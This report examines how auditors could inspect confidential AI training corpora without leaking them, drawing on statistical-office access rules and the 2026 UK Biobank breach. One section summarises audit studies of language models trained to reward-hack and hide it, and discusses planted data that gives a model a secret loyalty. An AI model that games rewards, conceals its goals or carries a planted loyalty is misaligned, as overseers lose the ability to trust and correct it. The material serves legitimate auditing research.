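# Giving auditors access to confidential AI training data without leaking it

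## What auditors look for in a training corpus and what can leak

A training corpus is all the text, images or other data that a developer uses to train an AI model. A large language model's corpus can contain hundreds of millions of documents, most of them copied from the web. Developers seldom publish these corpora, citing trade secrets, the privacy of people in the data, legal exposure and the danger of some of the material. Yet regulators, courts and researchers have questions about models that they can answer only by examining the data. An auditor therefore needs a way to inspect the corpus without its contents leaking. The auditor is an outsider who examines the data on behalf of a regulator, a court, the public or the developer itself. Statistical offices have dealt with a similar problem for decades in giving researchers access to census, tax and business records.

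### When testing the model is not enough

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a company trained its model on papers about making viruses spread more easily. An easy way to check is to test the model's knowledge of the subject. If the model has no search tool, a good answer shows that it learned the material somewhere in training. A poor answer is harder to interpret, because the training data may have contained no such text, or the company may have trained the model on plenty of it and suppressed the knowledge afterwards.

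*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared language models trained from scratch on a corpus filtered to remove text on dual-use biology with models trained on the full corpus and then put through "circuit breaking", which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics. Both kinds did about equally badly on ordinary test questions. But the models trained on the filtered corpus resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning (further training) on text related to biological threats, more than ten times as many as the circuit-broken models.

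An auditor with permission to fine-tune could run the same experiment on a company's model, and the result would be good evidence. Most external evaluators don't have that permission. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), they can often only send prompts and read the replies. Even a fine-tuning test shows only what the model retained, not which documents the company trained it on or whether the company's filter worked as claimed.

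Searching a training corpus can take little computation. O'Brien and colleagues first had a program check every document for two or more terms from a list of technical vocabulary. This cleared over 91% of the main corpus, leaving the rest for a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. The run took a day and a half on 80 processors and used less than 1% of the computation that went into training a model. But when EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, and the privacy-software group OpenMined tried a harmless version of the regulator's request on a private corpus, EleutherAI's *third party evals* reports that their keyword search missed some of the relevant documents.

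### Six questions and the work they take

Auditors can examine a corpus in four basic ways. They can count how much of it falls into a category, search it for a particular item, sample it by reading a random selection and estimating the rest, or read it in full. Nobody can read hundreds of millions of documents, so full reading is realistic only for small collections, such as the data for a final round of fine-tuning or the documents that software has flagged.

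| Does the corpus contain... | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| personal data? | A software search over a random sample, then human reading of whatever the software flags |
| copyrighted works? | A search for the named work and its near-copies; a count if the question is how much came from one publisher |
| illegal images? | A search of every image, since one match is enough and a sample would probably miss it |
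| hazardous knowledge? | A search for candidates, then a count of those that a classifier or an expert confirms |
| test questions? | A search for each question, including reworded versions |
| planted or skewed data? | A count for skew; for planted documents, a search if the auditor knows what to look for, and otherwise full reading of the most suspect part |

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit for personal data that was possible because the corpus, DataComp CommonPool, is public. The corpus holds 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. The researchers downloaded a random 0.1% of it, or 12.8 million items, extracted the text from the images, and ran a tool that flags names, card numbers and similar data. Many of the flags were false alarms, so they inspected the flagged items by eye. They found credit cards with their security codes,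 passports, driving licences and birth certificates.

To estimate how many résumés in the corpus could be traced to real people, the team started with a keyword search. It returned 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 images could still be downloaded. Human readers kept 805 that were legible and not obvious fakes. For 168 of these, the team found a real person online who matched the résumé on at least three points, such as job title, city and graduation year. Scaled up to the full corpus, this gives a 95% confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000 résumés of identifiable people. The estimate is a lower bound because the keywords missed some résumés and some people have no public profile.

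In the same audit, Hong and colleagues also checked the software that CommonPool's curators had supplied, which blurs faces by default. They ran a second face detector over 100,000 random images and confirmed by hand that 854 of them showed human faces where the curators' software had detected none. That implies the whole corpus has 100 to 119 million images with unblurred faces, although most of the faces are small. Auditors could not have obtained this estimate by querying a model trained on CommonPool.

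People most often hope to audit a model without access to its training corpus when the issue is copyright. The usual tool is membership inference, a family of statistical tests for whether a model predicts a text better than it would if the text had not been in its training data. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried it on news articles, which other sites often reprint with small changes. The test was set to give 1% false positives, but when an article was absent from the training data and a near-copy was present, it wrongly classified the article as present 99.7% of the time.

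In a real audit, if a share π of the absent articles has near-copies in the corpus, the overall false-positive rate is (1 − π) × 1% + π × 99.7%. If π is one fifth, the rate is about 21%, and the auditor cannot know π without seeing the corpus. Liu and colleagues tried deduplication, but after they removed the closest copies and retrained, looser copies still produced false positives more than 90% of the time at a setting meant to allow 5%.

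The test reliably detects that a model was trained on some version of the article. That may be all a publisher needs, but it is not enough to settle a dispute over whether the developer took the publisher's own page or a reprint. In a second experiment, on passages with natural near-copies, a test calibrated with the knowledge that near-copies were present could still tell whether the exact passage was there too. But in practice, an auditor can only get that knowledge from the corpus. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026), which studies image generators, warns that a negative result does not prove anything conclusive either, since the example may still have been used in training.

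Most membership tests need examples of the kind of material in question, but Thaker, Kale and colleagues (2025) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* that the law often bars auditors from holding illegal images. Without examples, the leading tests fail. Thaker and colleagues propose an alternative that detects up to eleven times as many true cases, but its result is still a statistical inference about a model. By contrast, the image dataset LAION-5B was withdrawn in December 2023 because a researcher found child sexual abuse material in the dataset itself.

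Auditors look for test questions in the corpus because a model trained on them gets an inflated score. CommonPool's curators removed images that overlapped with standard evaluation sets before release, so this kind of search is feasible. It is harder when the test is private, because the auditor must have the questions compared with the corpus without revealing them to the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) uses the term "mutual privacy problem" for cases like this, in which each side needs information the other wants to keep private.

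Planted data is the hardest of the six to find. Suppose someone scattered 40,000 documents through a corpus of 400 million to give a model a secret loyalty. One document in 10,000 would be planted, so an auditor who read 1,000 at random would have about a one in ten chance of seeing any of them.

### The hidden-objective experiment

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a language model's hidden goal. They trained the model to exploit flaws in the scoring system used in its training ("reward hacking") and not to admit to this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the goal, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three found it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's weights (the numbers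 it learned in training) and its training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model through an interface did not.

The experiment is decent evidence that deep access helps auditors, but weak evidence that the training data in particular does. The team that failed lacked both the weights and the data, so the comparison between teams cannot separate their effects. The experiment also included only one such team and one model.

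AuditBench offers a partial check, since its auditors had no access to the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with hidden behaviours and tested an automated investigator on them. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool had the model continue many different text openings, and it did best, at up to 86.6%, on models that had learned their behaviour from written documents. Another strong tool had the model write the user's side of a conversation, which revealed the kinds of users in its training data. The most successful methods therefore worked partly by recovering traces of the training data through the model. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and been trained most heavily not to confess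 it.

This suggests that the data itself would have helped, perhaps a great deal, but no investigator in AuditBench had it, so the size of the gain is unknown. The investigator also ran on a fairly light model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might have needed the data less. Goyal and colleagues have a method that could measure the gain. They test how well an audit does with every combination of the auditor's resources, but so far the only resources they have varied are access to the model's internals, number of queries and computing power.

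### Five things that can leak

An auditor who gets the right answer can still leave with a lot of other confidential information. Developers probably worry first about leaking the documents themselves. A rival with a copy would save the cost of collecting, licensing and cleaning them, and others could get the copyrighted works for free.

Personal information can leak even if no documents do, because one line in an auditor's notes is enough to expose someone to fraudsters or stalkers. Hong and colleagues rewrote captions and inserted false details in their paper so that nobody could trace the examples, even though the corpus was already public. They also note that the search tool for LAION-5B, meant to let people find their own images and have them removed, could help anyone gathering information on someone else.

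Hazardous content helps people who want to do harm, and a successful audit creates a new danger by reducing hundreds of millions of documents to a short list of the worst ones. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without biothreat text could still use such information when someone supplied it in the prompt, so the list would help even a person whose model had learned none of it.

Corpus composition, meaning which sources a corpus contains, in what proportions, and how the developer filtered them, is often the most valuable secret of all. Competitors gain most from it. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of disclosure:

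- at the lowest, the developer names the topics and websites it excluded and the dual-use topics it included;
- at the middle level, it gives the proportion of dual-use material and an estimate of how much got past its filters;
- at the highest, it discloses the full proportions and the filtering process, and lets evaluators query the data under control.

They warn that the highest level could let competitors copy a developer's curation methods and let adversaries exploit what they learn about its safety training. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. The composition of the corpus is hard to protect because totals reveal it. A census office publishes totals because they reveal little about any one person, but an AI developer may want to hide totals such as the share of its corpus that is computer code or medical text.

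An audit can also leak evidence that somebody could use in a lawsuit. Authors, publishers, regulators and people whose data the developer took all stand to gain from it. The public may well want this evidence out, unlike the other kinds of leaked information. A developer will still count the leak as a loss, and Hong and colleagues concede that audits like theirs could make companies more secretive for fear of legal risk.

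### The Five Safes, and who holds the data

Statistical offices organise decisions about confidential data with the Five Safes, a framework Felix Ritchie devised at the UK's Office for National Statistics in the winter of 2002–03. It covers whether the use of the data is appropriate (safe projects), whether the users can be trusted with it (safe people), whether the place of work prevents unauthorised use (safe settings), how much the data itself could disclose (safe data), and whether the results could reveal anything confidential (safe outputs). Each is a matter of degree, so strictness on one can make up for leniency on another. For example, a file that anyone may download has to be harmless in itself, while vetted researchers in a locked-down facility can work with very sensitive records. The framework is a way of thinking about access and sets no technical standard.

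It carries over to training corpora with one large difference. In an AI audit, the data holder, the body that possesses the data and runs the access, is usually the company under audit. A census office holds records about other people and has little to lose if a researcher finds that wages fell, but an audited company has a motive to answer all five questions in its own favour. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, observe that without legal standards or incentives, organisations under audit already grant access mainly on their own terms. Even restrictions imposed for a respectable reason can make an audit less accurate. In the paper's simulated fairness audits of two decision-making models, one for recidivism and one for healthcare coverage, common ways of trimming and anonymising individual records could sharply raise the auditor's error rate.

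## Accreditation, approved purposes and penalties

A data holder assesses two of the Five Safes, the project and the person, before anyone sees a record. Statistical offices do this by examining the proposal, vetting the applicant and threatening punishment. Suppose an economist wants confidential business records to study whether firms that buy robots cut wages, and applies in both the United States and the United Kingdom.

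### Getting access in the United States

The US Census Bureau and its partner agencies admit outsiders through the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDCs), a network of more than 30 secure sites, mostly on university campuses and in Federal Reserve Banks. Applicants must show in a written proposal that public data could not answer their question and that the work would benefit the bureau's own programmes. At least two subject specialists read each proposal, and the bureau takes up to twelve weeks to decide, according to its *Restricted-Use Data Application Process*. The purpose must be statistical, and the bureau prohibits commercial, regulatory and enforcement uses.

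Once the project is approved, the economist can submit the paperwork for a background check. This involves fingerprints, online training, an interview, and questions about past addresses, jobs and foreign travel. Applicants need the backing of a US institution and must have lived in the country for 36 of the past 60 months. The bureau tells them to allow at least three to four months. If the proposal review takes its full twelve weeks, the economist will wait about six months or more before starting work.

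At the end, the economist swears an oath and receives Special Sworn Status, which makes them subject to the same criminal law as the bureau's own staff. According to FSRDC's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026), the maximum penalty for disclosing confidential information is a $250,000 fine, five years in prison, or both. The duty of confidentiality lasts for life.

Each centre sets its own access fee, and some agencies also charge for their data or for the sworn status. Researchers who want to link their own file on individuals to the bureau's records can expect to pay at least $25,000 per dataset, according to the bureau's 2024 figures.

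The White House's *M-23-04* (2022), a memo to federal agencies, warned that a researcher's trusted status at one agency may not transfer to another. An agency can also stop taking applications, as the National Center for Education Statistics had by June 2026, according to the *Standard Application Process (SAP) Portal Applicant User Guide* (2026).

### Getting access in the United Kingdom

Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017 requires separate approval for researchers, projects and facilities. A researcher first takes Safe Researcher Training, a course on the law and on handling confidential data that ends in a test, then applies to the Office for National Statistics (ONS) for accreditation. This takes about three to five weeks, according to *Researcher approvals and training*, a guidance page from Research Data Scotland. People with less experience can get provisional accreditation if a fully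 accredited member of their team supervises them. The law requires the names of accredited researchers to appear on a public register.

The project needs its own approval. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Accessing Data via the Research Accreditation Framework*, the secure facility that will host the work sends the application to the Research Accreditation Panel, where three members, at least one of them independent, consider it. They use a code of practice that Parliament approved in 2018 to judge whether the research serves the public interest. The economist's employer normally signs an agreement with the facility too, so that the facility can hold the employer responsible as well as the economist.

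Under the Act, a researcher who unlawfully discloses personal information faces up to two years in prison. For lesser offences, the facility can suspend access and the Authority can withdraw accreditation.

The two schemes differ most in who judges the project. In the United States, the agency that holds the data decides, based on what the project will do for the agency. In Britain, a panel with at least one outside member decides, based on public benefit. The panel isn't wholly independent, because the Authority that created it also oversees the ONS, which holds much of the data.

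### Careless users and malicious ones

Most of the American penalties are for people who make mistakes. Suppose the economist emails a colleague a result that the bureau would have cleared if anyone had asked. The FSRDC handbook sets out what follows for census and tax data:

- for a first offence, a suspension and a warning letter, normally copied to the researcher's supervisor;
- for a second, a one-year ban on applying for new projects and a letter to the head of the institution;
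- for a third, loss of sworn status and a lifetime ban.

The bureau can choose not to send the first letter to the supervisor if the release was an accident, especially if the researcher admitted it. If the release broke confidentiality law, the bureau suspends the researcher's status immediately and may refer the case for prosecution. A centre can be closed temporarily or permanently after two breaches within twelve months, which gives everyone who works there a reason to watch their colleagues.

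Neither country appears to publish a regular count of breaches by approved researchers, or one that separates accidents from deliberate misuse. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate a breach rate for either scheme.

The lack of figures has allowed a long dispute about what kind of user the rules should be designed for. Much of the technical literature on confidentiality assumes an intruder who will use any available means to extract a secret. Felix Ritchie, who devised the Five Safes and ran the ONS's secure research facility, disagrees with this approach. He says the breaches that facilities know about came from genuine researchers who misunderstood a rule or took a shortcut, and that a thief is unlikely to spend months on an application when easier targets exist. He also argues that rules written with a thief in mind annoy honest users, who then look for ways around them. Ritchie would rather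 put the effort into training and into a relationship in which researchers report their own mistakes.

One objection is that facilities mostly catch careless people. A competent thief would leave no trace, so the record would be full of accidents whether or not thefts had occurred. One deliberate leak can also do more damage than many careless emails, and nobody can undo it.

For census data, Ritchie's argument is probably the stronger one. An academic has little use for a stranger's payroll, and losing access could end a research career. But the argument depends on the data being worth little to the people who see it, which is much less true of an AI developer's training corpus.

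### When the government changes the rules

Penalties for researchers do not restrain the government that promises confidentiality. William Seltzer and Margo Anderson documented the best-known case in *After Pearl Harbor* (2000) and *Census Confidentiality under the Second War Powers Act* (2007). Before the 1940 census, the US government assured the public that nobody would be harmed by answering. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the Census Bureau gave the military tables showing where people of Japanese ancestry lived on the West Coast, in some cities block by block. The Army used the tables when it forced more than 100,000 people from their homes into camps. The tables did not breach the confidentiality rule because they named nobody.

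The bureau later supplied names as well. In March 1942 Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, which let the government override census confidentiality for the war effort. In August 1943 the Treasury asked for the names of people of Japanese ancestry living in the Washington area. Within about a week the bureau had given the Secret Service, then part of the Treasury, a list of 79 people. The Act made this disclosure legal, so the criminal penalties did not apply. Census confidentiality returned in 1947. Seltzer and Anderson documented this one transfer of names, but the same law would have permitted others.

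A current dispute concerns officials to whom the government itself gave access. In August 2025 Charles Borges, then chief data officer of the Social Security Administration, complained to Congress. The Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (2025) sets out his allegation that staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, had made a live copy of the agency's master database of Social Security numbers in a cloud environment. The copy apparently had no security oversight from the agency and no tracking of who opened it. According to the complaint, data on more than 300 million people was at risk. The agency replied that it kept the data in a long-standing, secure environment, according to SiliconANGLE's *Whistleblower says DOGE copied Social Security data to insecure cloud environment*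 (2025).

In January 2026 the government corrected its earlier testimony in a lawsuit over DOGE's access. *The Trump administration admits even more ways DOGE accessed sensitive personal data* (2026), an NPR story published by Michigan Public, describes the main admissions, which concerned separate incidents in March 2025. DOGE staff had shared data through an unapproved outside server, and the agency could not determine what they had shared or whether it was still on the server. One staff member had also sent a password-protected file, believed to list about 1,000 people, to the Department of Homeland Security and to DOGE associates outside the agency, which had not been able to open the file. Another was still searching the master database on the morning of the day officials told the court that all access had ended.

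A second whistleblower complaint, which became public in March 2026, alleged that a former DOGE engineer had taken copies of two databases to use at a new private employer. According to American Oversight's *What Did DOGE Do With Your Data?* (2026), the complaint also claimed that the engineer expected a presidential pardon if this proved illegal. The agency, the engineer and the company have denied the allegations (WYSU, 2026).

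These questions were still open in November 2026. In April a federal appeals court removed the limits on DOGE's access, finding that the challengers had not shown they were likely to suffer irreparable harm without the limits (Bloomberg Government, *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal*, 2026). The case continued in the lower court, where the judge issued an order on discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence. In June she refused to rescind or suspend the order (Hollander, *AFSCME v. Social Security Administration*, 2026). In July two senators complained of "inadequate responses" from the agency (FedScoop, *Senators push Bisignano on DOGE’s SSA moves after ‘inadequate responses’*, 2026). American Oversight, a watchdog group, sued in November for emails that might show who had the data.

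The DOGE staff had not come through a research accreditation scheme, so the case is not evidence of how accredited researchers behave. It does show how much the penalties rely on good records and on leaders who want to enforce them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also ran into the records problem at four other agencies. It reported in *DOGE Data Protection* (2026) that it could not establish how much access DOGE teams had received there.

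### Which rules suit an AI audit

The American rules on approved purposes would forbid most audits of AI companies if they were copied word for word. An economist may use census data to describe firms as a group, but not to make decisions about a particular firm. An AI audit is about a particular firm, and a regulator may well act on the result. The requirement that a project benefit the data holder would be even worse, because a developer could reject any audit it expected to find embarrassing.

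The British public-interest test fits much better, provided someone other than the developer applies it. A narrow purpose also protects the developer. For example, an auditor approved to search for papers on making viruses more transmissible has no reason to see what share of the corpus is computer code.

The American scheme has one closer precedent. The bureau can grant Special Sworn Status to people whom federal law requires to audit or investigate the bureau itself. They are given access because they have a legal duty to do this work, whether or not it benefits the bureau. An AI auditor would need a similar legal basis to gain access to an unwilling developer's data.

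Choosing the auditors is harder, because the people best able to judge a training corpus have often built one. Many of them work for a rival of the audited company, or might like to, and could take the company's secrets there. Others may hope for a job at the audited company and go easy on it. A rule against one of these conflicts of interest may do little to prevent the other.

Security checks can't stop auditors from remembering what they saw. The FSRDCs ban phones, internet use and the removal of handwritten notes, and they forbid researchers to discuss uncleared results outside. These rules work reasonably well for census records, because nobody can memorise thousands of them and a single record is seldom worth much. But anyone could remember a few percentages describing a training corpus and a clever filtering rule, and these could save a competitor months of experiments. A former auditor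 could use them at a new job without sending a file or breaking into a computer. The developer would struggle to prove a leak, because the results would look like ordinary good engineering.

The threat of punishment is also weaker for AI auditors. Losing a research centre harms dozens of a university's own staff, so the university has good reason to enforce the rules. Specialist AI audit firms are few and often small. Banning one could remove a good part of the available expertise, and its employees could move elsewhere. Losing accreditation may also matter less to an auditor leaving for industry, who may never need it again, than to an academic economist who expects to keep using census data.

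Census law doesn't cover a private company's training data, so the developer would usually have to rely on a contract. Stealing trade secrets is a federal crime in the United States, punishable by up to ten years in prison. But prosecutors must prove intent, so this law would do little about a careless auditor.

### Cooling-off periods, conflict rules and liability

A cooling-off period would stop auditors from joining a rival until the secrets they had seen were out of date. American financial auditing has a similar rule, but its purpose is to keep auditors independent of their clients. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an accounting firm cannot audit a listed company if one of the company's top executives worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. The rule does not stop auditors from taking secrets to a competitor.

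A ban on working for rivals would be harder to enforce. California, where several leading AI developers have their headquarters, generally voids contracts that stop people from taking another job, so a cooling-off rule there would probably need legislation. Somebody would also have to pay auditors during the waiting period, because few AI engineers would give up a year of industry wages to do an audit.

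As a less burdensome safeguard, an accreditation body could require auditors to declare their employers, funders and shareholdings, and could exclude anyone currently working for a competitor. EU platform law already requires vetted researchers to be independent of commercial interests. A strict version of that rule for AI would exclude many of the people who understand the data. One compromise would be to let experts with conflicts of interest design the searches and classifiers, while people without conflicts run them and read the documents. The developer should be able to object to a named auditor but should have to give its reasons to an independent panel, because a developer with a veto could use the conflict rules to keep out its most competent critics.

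Liability would give auditors a financial reason to be careful. A fact sheet from ARDC, the American research centre in Atlanta, says that researchers from outside the federal government are already responsible for their own negligent or wrongful acts, even if they have sworn status. But a small non-profit could not pay for the loss of a secret worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and unlimited liability would mainly deter honest applicants. A better rule would cap damages for accidents that auditors report promptly and leave deliberate leaks uncapped. The FSRDCs follow the same logic when they treat researchers who own up more leniently.

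When a researcher denies a breach involving data other than personal information, the Census Bureau's division chief decides whether it took place, but must consult at least one centre director who was not involved in the incident. This is a modest safeguard even at a statistical office. A developer with the same power could accuse an auditor of a breach just as the auditor was about to report something damaging, so the accreditation body or a court should decide instead.

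## Secure rooms and remote desktops, and how UK Biobank's data got out

A secure research facility is a room or remote desktop where approved users can analyse confidential data but cannot freely copy it out. This restriction adds to vetting and penalties, which rely on users choosing to follow the rules. It provides the "safe settings" part of the Five Safes.

### From the supervised room to the remote desktop

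The strictest design is a supervised room, like those at the American research data centres. The researcher travels to the site, leaves their phone outside and works at a terminal connected to a remote server, and staff know who is sitting at the desk.

France's Centre d'accès sécurisé aux données (CASD), a public body that gives researchers access to confidential tax, business and health records, instead sends researchers a small sealed computer called the SD-Box. The researcher adds a screen and keyboard, then logs in with a smart card and a fingerprint. The box only displays a session running on CASD's servers. It stores no data, and the user cannot plug in a memory stick, print a page or browse the web. CASD doesn't have to trust the university's computers, but it must prepare and maintain every box.

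A remote desktop needs no special hardware. With SecureLab, a service of the UK Data Service, researchers use their ordinary work computers to operate a desktop that runs on the service's machines. The researcher's computer receives pictures of that desktop and sends back keystrokes and mouse movements, so the data files never reach it. This is cheap and works over long distances, but the service has little control over the room the researcher is in, where someone else may be able to read the screen.

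In all three designs, users can run their own analyses inside, but files can enter or leave only through a checkpoint. For outgoing files, the checkpoint is an airlock, a technical barrier that holds every file until it has passed output checking (a review for confidential content). The airlock works only if files have no other way out. The user puts a table or chart in an outgoing folder, and the system locks the file so that nobody can alter it. A checker then opens the file and either releases or refuses it.

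### What each control can and cannot stop

| Control | What it stops | What gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| No internet connection | Emailing a file or uploading it to a website | A phone pointed at the screen |
| No copying, printing or memory sticks | Moving a file to the user's own computer | Handwritten notes, or retyping figures on another machine |
| Fingerprint or one-time code at login | A stranger with a stolen password | A user who logs in and lets a colleague take over |
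| Logged sessions | Nothing at the time, although users may behave better if they know about the log | Anything done away from the keyboard, or that nobody looks for in the log |
| Checks on imported files | Malicious software, and outside lists that could put names to anonymous records | A short program or list typed in by hand |
| Airlock | The export of large numbers of records | A few facts hidden in a result that looks ordinary |

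Staff in a supervised room can also spot phones and notes, which a remote service cannot. Neither arrangement can stop users from remembering what they read.

The remaining ways to take data out are slow, which limits the damage for some kinds of data. Someone filming a remote desktop would need nearly three hours to capture a file of half a million one-line records, at 50 records to a screen and one screen a second. The log would show them paging steadily through the entire file.

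### UK Biobank before the breach

UK Biobank is a charity that holds questionnaires, physical measurements, genetic data and linked medical records for 500,000 volunteers recruited between 2006 and 2010. Researchers anywhere in the world can apply to use the data for health research in the public interest. In April 2026 the charity learned that people were offering some of the data for sale on a Chinese shopping site.

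UK Biobank's Oversight Committee gives the fullest account of the breach in a report published in June (UK Biobank, 2026). The committee was not fully independent. All five members already chaired or sat on other UK Biobank committees, and its secretary, the charity's general counsel, was also one of the executives it interviewed. It did bring in an outside risk expert, whose comments appear in the report.

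When UK Biobank opened its data to researchers in 2012, it removed names, addresses, dates of birth and health service numbers, then let researchers download the rest. Each researcher's institution signed a Material Transfer Agreement, promising to keep the data secure, not share it, and delete it when the project ended, usually after three years. Over the next 12 years, more than 4,000 projects received data this way.

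The charity believed this followed the Five Safes. It vetted researchers, approved projects and removed direct identifiers. But for safe settings it relied on the security terms of the contract, which could not stop anyone from copying a file. For safe outputs it reviewed researchers' publications, by which time the results were already out.

UK Biobank's committee points out that the cloud software behind today's secure facilities did not exist in 2012. That is a fair defence for a study with users worldwide, though by then statistical offices had been running secure rooms and remote terminals on a smaller scale for years.

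UK Biobank began building its own analysis platform in 2020 and opened it to all researchers in September 2021. It built the platform mainly because its data was becoming too large for researchers to keep downloading. In the platform's specification, UK Biobank expected the data to grow to about 15 petabytes (15 million gigabytes) within five years. Genome sequences were available only on the platform from the start, but researchers could still download most of the other data.

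In 2024 UK Biobank made the platform the default. New projects had to work there, and by the end of August its engineers had marked every data file UK Biobank supplied as non-downloadable. About 3,000 existing projects could keep the copies they already had until their contracts ended, and some researchers received exemptions.

The block had a serious gap because the platform let researchers download files they had created themselves, so that they could take out their results. Someone could open a table of patient records, change it slightly, save it as a new file and download it. The rules and the compulsory training forbade this, but nobody checked the files on their way out.

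UK Biobank knew that the platform had no airlock. In 2025 it agreed with the government and NHS England, which runs the health service in England, to keep family doctors' records off the platform until it could check outputs. It began specifying an automated checking system that spring and started looking for suppliers in February 2026. It wanted automation because it estimated manual checks would take more than 80 full-time staff.

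In March 2026, a month before the listings came to light, the privacy campaign group medConfidential wrote in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that the platform seemed to have no output checking and that nobody independent had assessed it against the Five Safes. UK Biobank could have suspended exports while it built the airlock, but doing so would have held up thousands of researchers.

### The listings of April 2026

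On 14 April 2026 someone, presumably a researcher in China, emailed UK Biobank anonymously to say that its data was for sale on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff looked through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that were already public. Three appeared to offer records of individual participants.

UK Biobank could trace these listings because it replaces participants' names with code numbers and can match those numbers to the project that received them. A screenshot from a seller was enough to identify the project.

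One seller advertised tables that covered all 500,000 participants and included diagnosis codes. UK Biobank staff posed as a buyer, obtained screenshots and traced them to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's head said a postgraduate who was not registered on it had logged in with a colleague's credentials, exported the data and offered it for sale. Another listing led to Tongji Hospital, where a temporary employee had reportedly used a registered researcher's account to do much the same.

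The third listing remains unexplained. Its screenshot showed code numbers that UK Biobank had issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. The hospital contacted the seller and reviewed the dataset, but that dataset matched one supplied to a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital.

UK Biobank's committee believes that in all three cases somebody altered records on the platform and then exported them. It warns that it relied heavily on the institutions' own accounts, which it could do little to verify. The Second Xiangya project had also downloaded data in earlier years. If any of the data for sale came from an old download, an airlock on the platform would not have prevented that leak.

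UK Biobank told the data protection regulator on 17 April, the government on 20 April and its full board on 21 April. Alibaba removed the listings. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, although a contractor working for the charity obtained an extract from the Tongji listing. UK Biobank banned four hospitals.

On 23 April a minister announced the breach in the House of Commons. The same day, at the government's request, UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone, which cut off running analyses. It emailed 28,582 researchers to say it expected to reopen in early May.

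The outside expert observed that UK Biobank might never have learned of the sales without the anonymous email. Its tools for spotting its data online had missed these listings. The company operating the platform checked for unusual downloads only after the fact. UK Biobank obtained archived logs going back to mid-2024 and began reviewing them after the breach. In *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures* (2026), Inoue and Viberg Johansson use the case to argue that logging has to come with institutional responsibility for what happens to the data later.

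The case also complicates Felix Ritchie's argument that a thief is unlikely to spend months on an application. The sellers at Second Xiangya and Tongji apparently never applied themselves, but used the login of somebody who had.

### Accidental postings and the dispute over re-identification

UK Biobank also had careless users of the kind Ritchie describes. A month before the listings, the *Guardian* reported that researchers had repeatedly and accidentally uploaded UK Biobank data to GitHub, a website for sharing computer code. Luc Rocher and Jessica Morley write in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that the charity had to issue at least 80 legal takedown notices. One file contained millions of hospital diagnoses and appointment dates for over 400,000 participants.

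The postings happened because journals commonly require researchers to publish their analysis code, and some researchers uploaded the data along with it. Anyone could copy the data before a takedown notice took effect. By UK Biobank's count, about 1,500 institutions had been allowed to download data before August 2024, and about 700 had failed to confirm that they had deleted it.

UK Biobank responded that the data was "de-identified", meaning it had removed names and other direct identifiers. It says it knows of no case in 14 years in which anyone identified a participant without that person's active cooperation. Rocher and Morley reply that a person's combination of ordinary demographic and health details is often unique. The *Guardian* had correctly picked out one participant from two easily known facts. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) had estimated that 15 demographic details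 would identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset.

Rocher and Morley are more convincing here. The absence of known re-identifications is weak evidence of safety, because someone who looked up a neighbour's diagnoses would have no reason to tell UK Biobank. The participant in the *Guardian*'s test cooperated, but that matters little if a neighbour or colleague would have known the same two facts. British guidance treats data as personal if someone could re-identify people in it with public sources and ordinary investigation, even if nobody has done so.

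Still, one successful match does not show how often the method would work across half a million people. UK Biobank's committee concedes that hard evidence on the risk is lacking, and it wants a study that takes the latest AI models into account.

### Nine recommendations and a slow reopening

UK Biobank's board accepted all nine of the committee's recommendations:

1. Report serious incidents to the board within 24 hours.
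2. Set up email and postal services that can contact every participant on the same day.
3. Commission an outside security review of the charity's data and systems.
4. Review the whole process for giving researchers access, including tougher sanctions.
5. Create a security team to look for misuse and for data posted online.
6. Get researchers to delete data they have downloaded, and audit whether they have.
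7. Stop downloads of individual records with an airlock, manual at first and automated later.
8. Commission research into the risk of re-identification.
9. Reconsider how much risk the board is willing to accept.

An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said the most important change was preventing downloads of participant-level data. The rule against these downloads dates from 2024, and the airlock would enforce it. The sixth recommendation may be the hardest to carry out, because auditors can inspect the computers an institution declares but cannot prove that no other copy of the data exists.

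The platform stayed closed for much longer than the few weeks UK Biobank had first suggested. In *UKB-RAP* (2026), Collins, the charity's chief executive, told researchers to expect a phased reopening from September. At first they would be able to work on the platform but not export anything. Later in the year staff would check a limited number of exports by hand, and an automated system would follow by early 2027. The detailed timetable in the committee's report gives a later date for the checking software, between April and June 2027.

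UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* gives three conditions for restoring access. Outside experts must confirm that the platform is secure, the public bodies that supply health records must approve, and each project and institution must be up to date with its training, reports and deletions. Every download will have to pass through an airlock, and similar controls will block uploads from untrusted sources.

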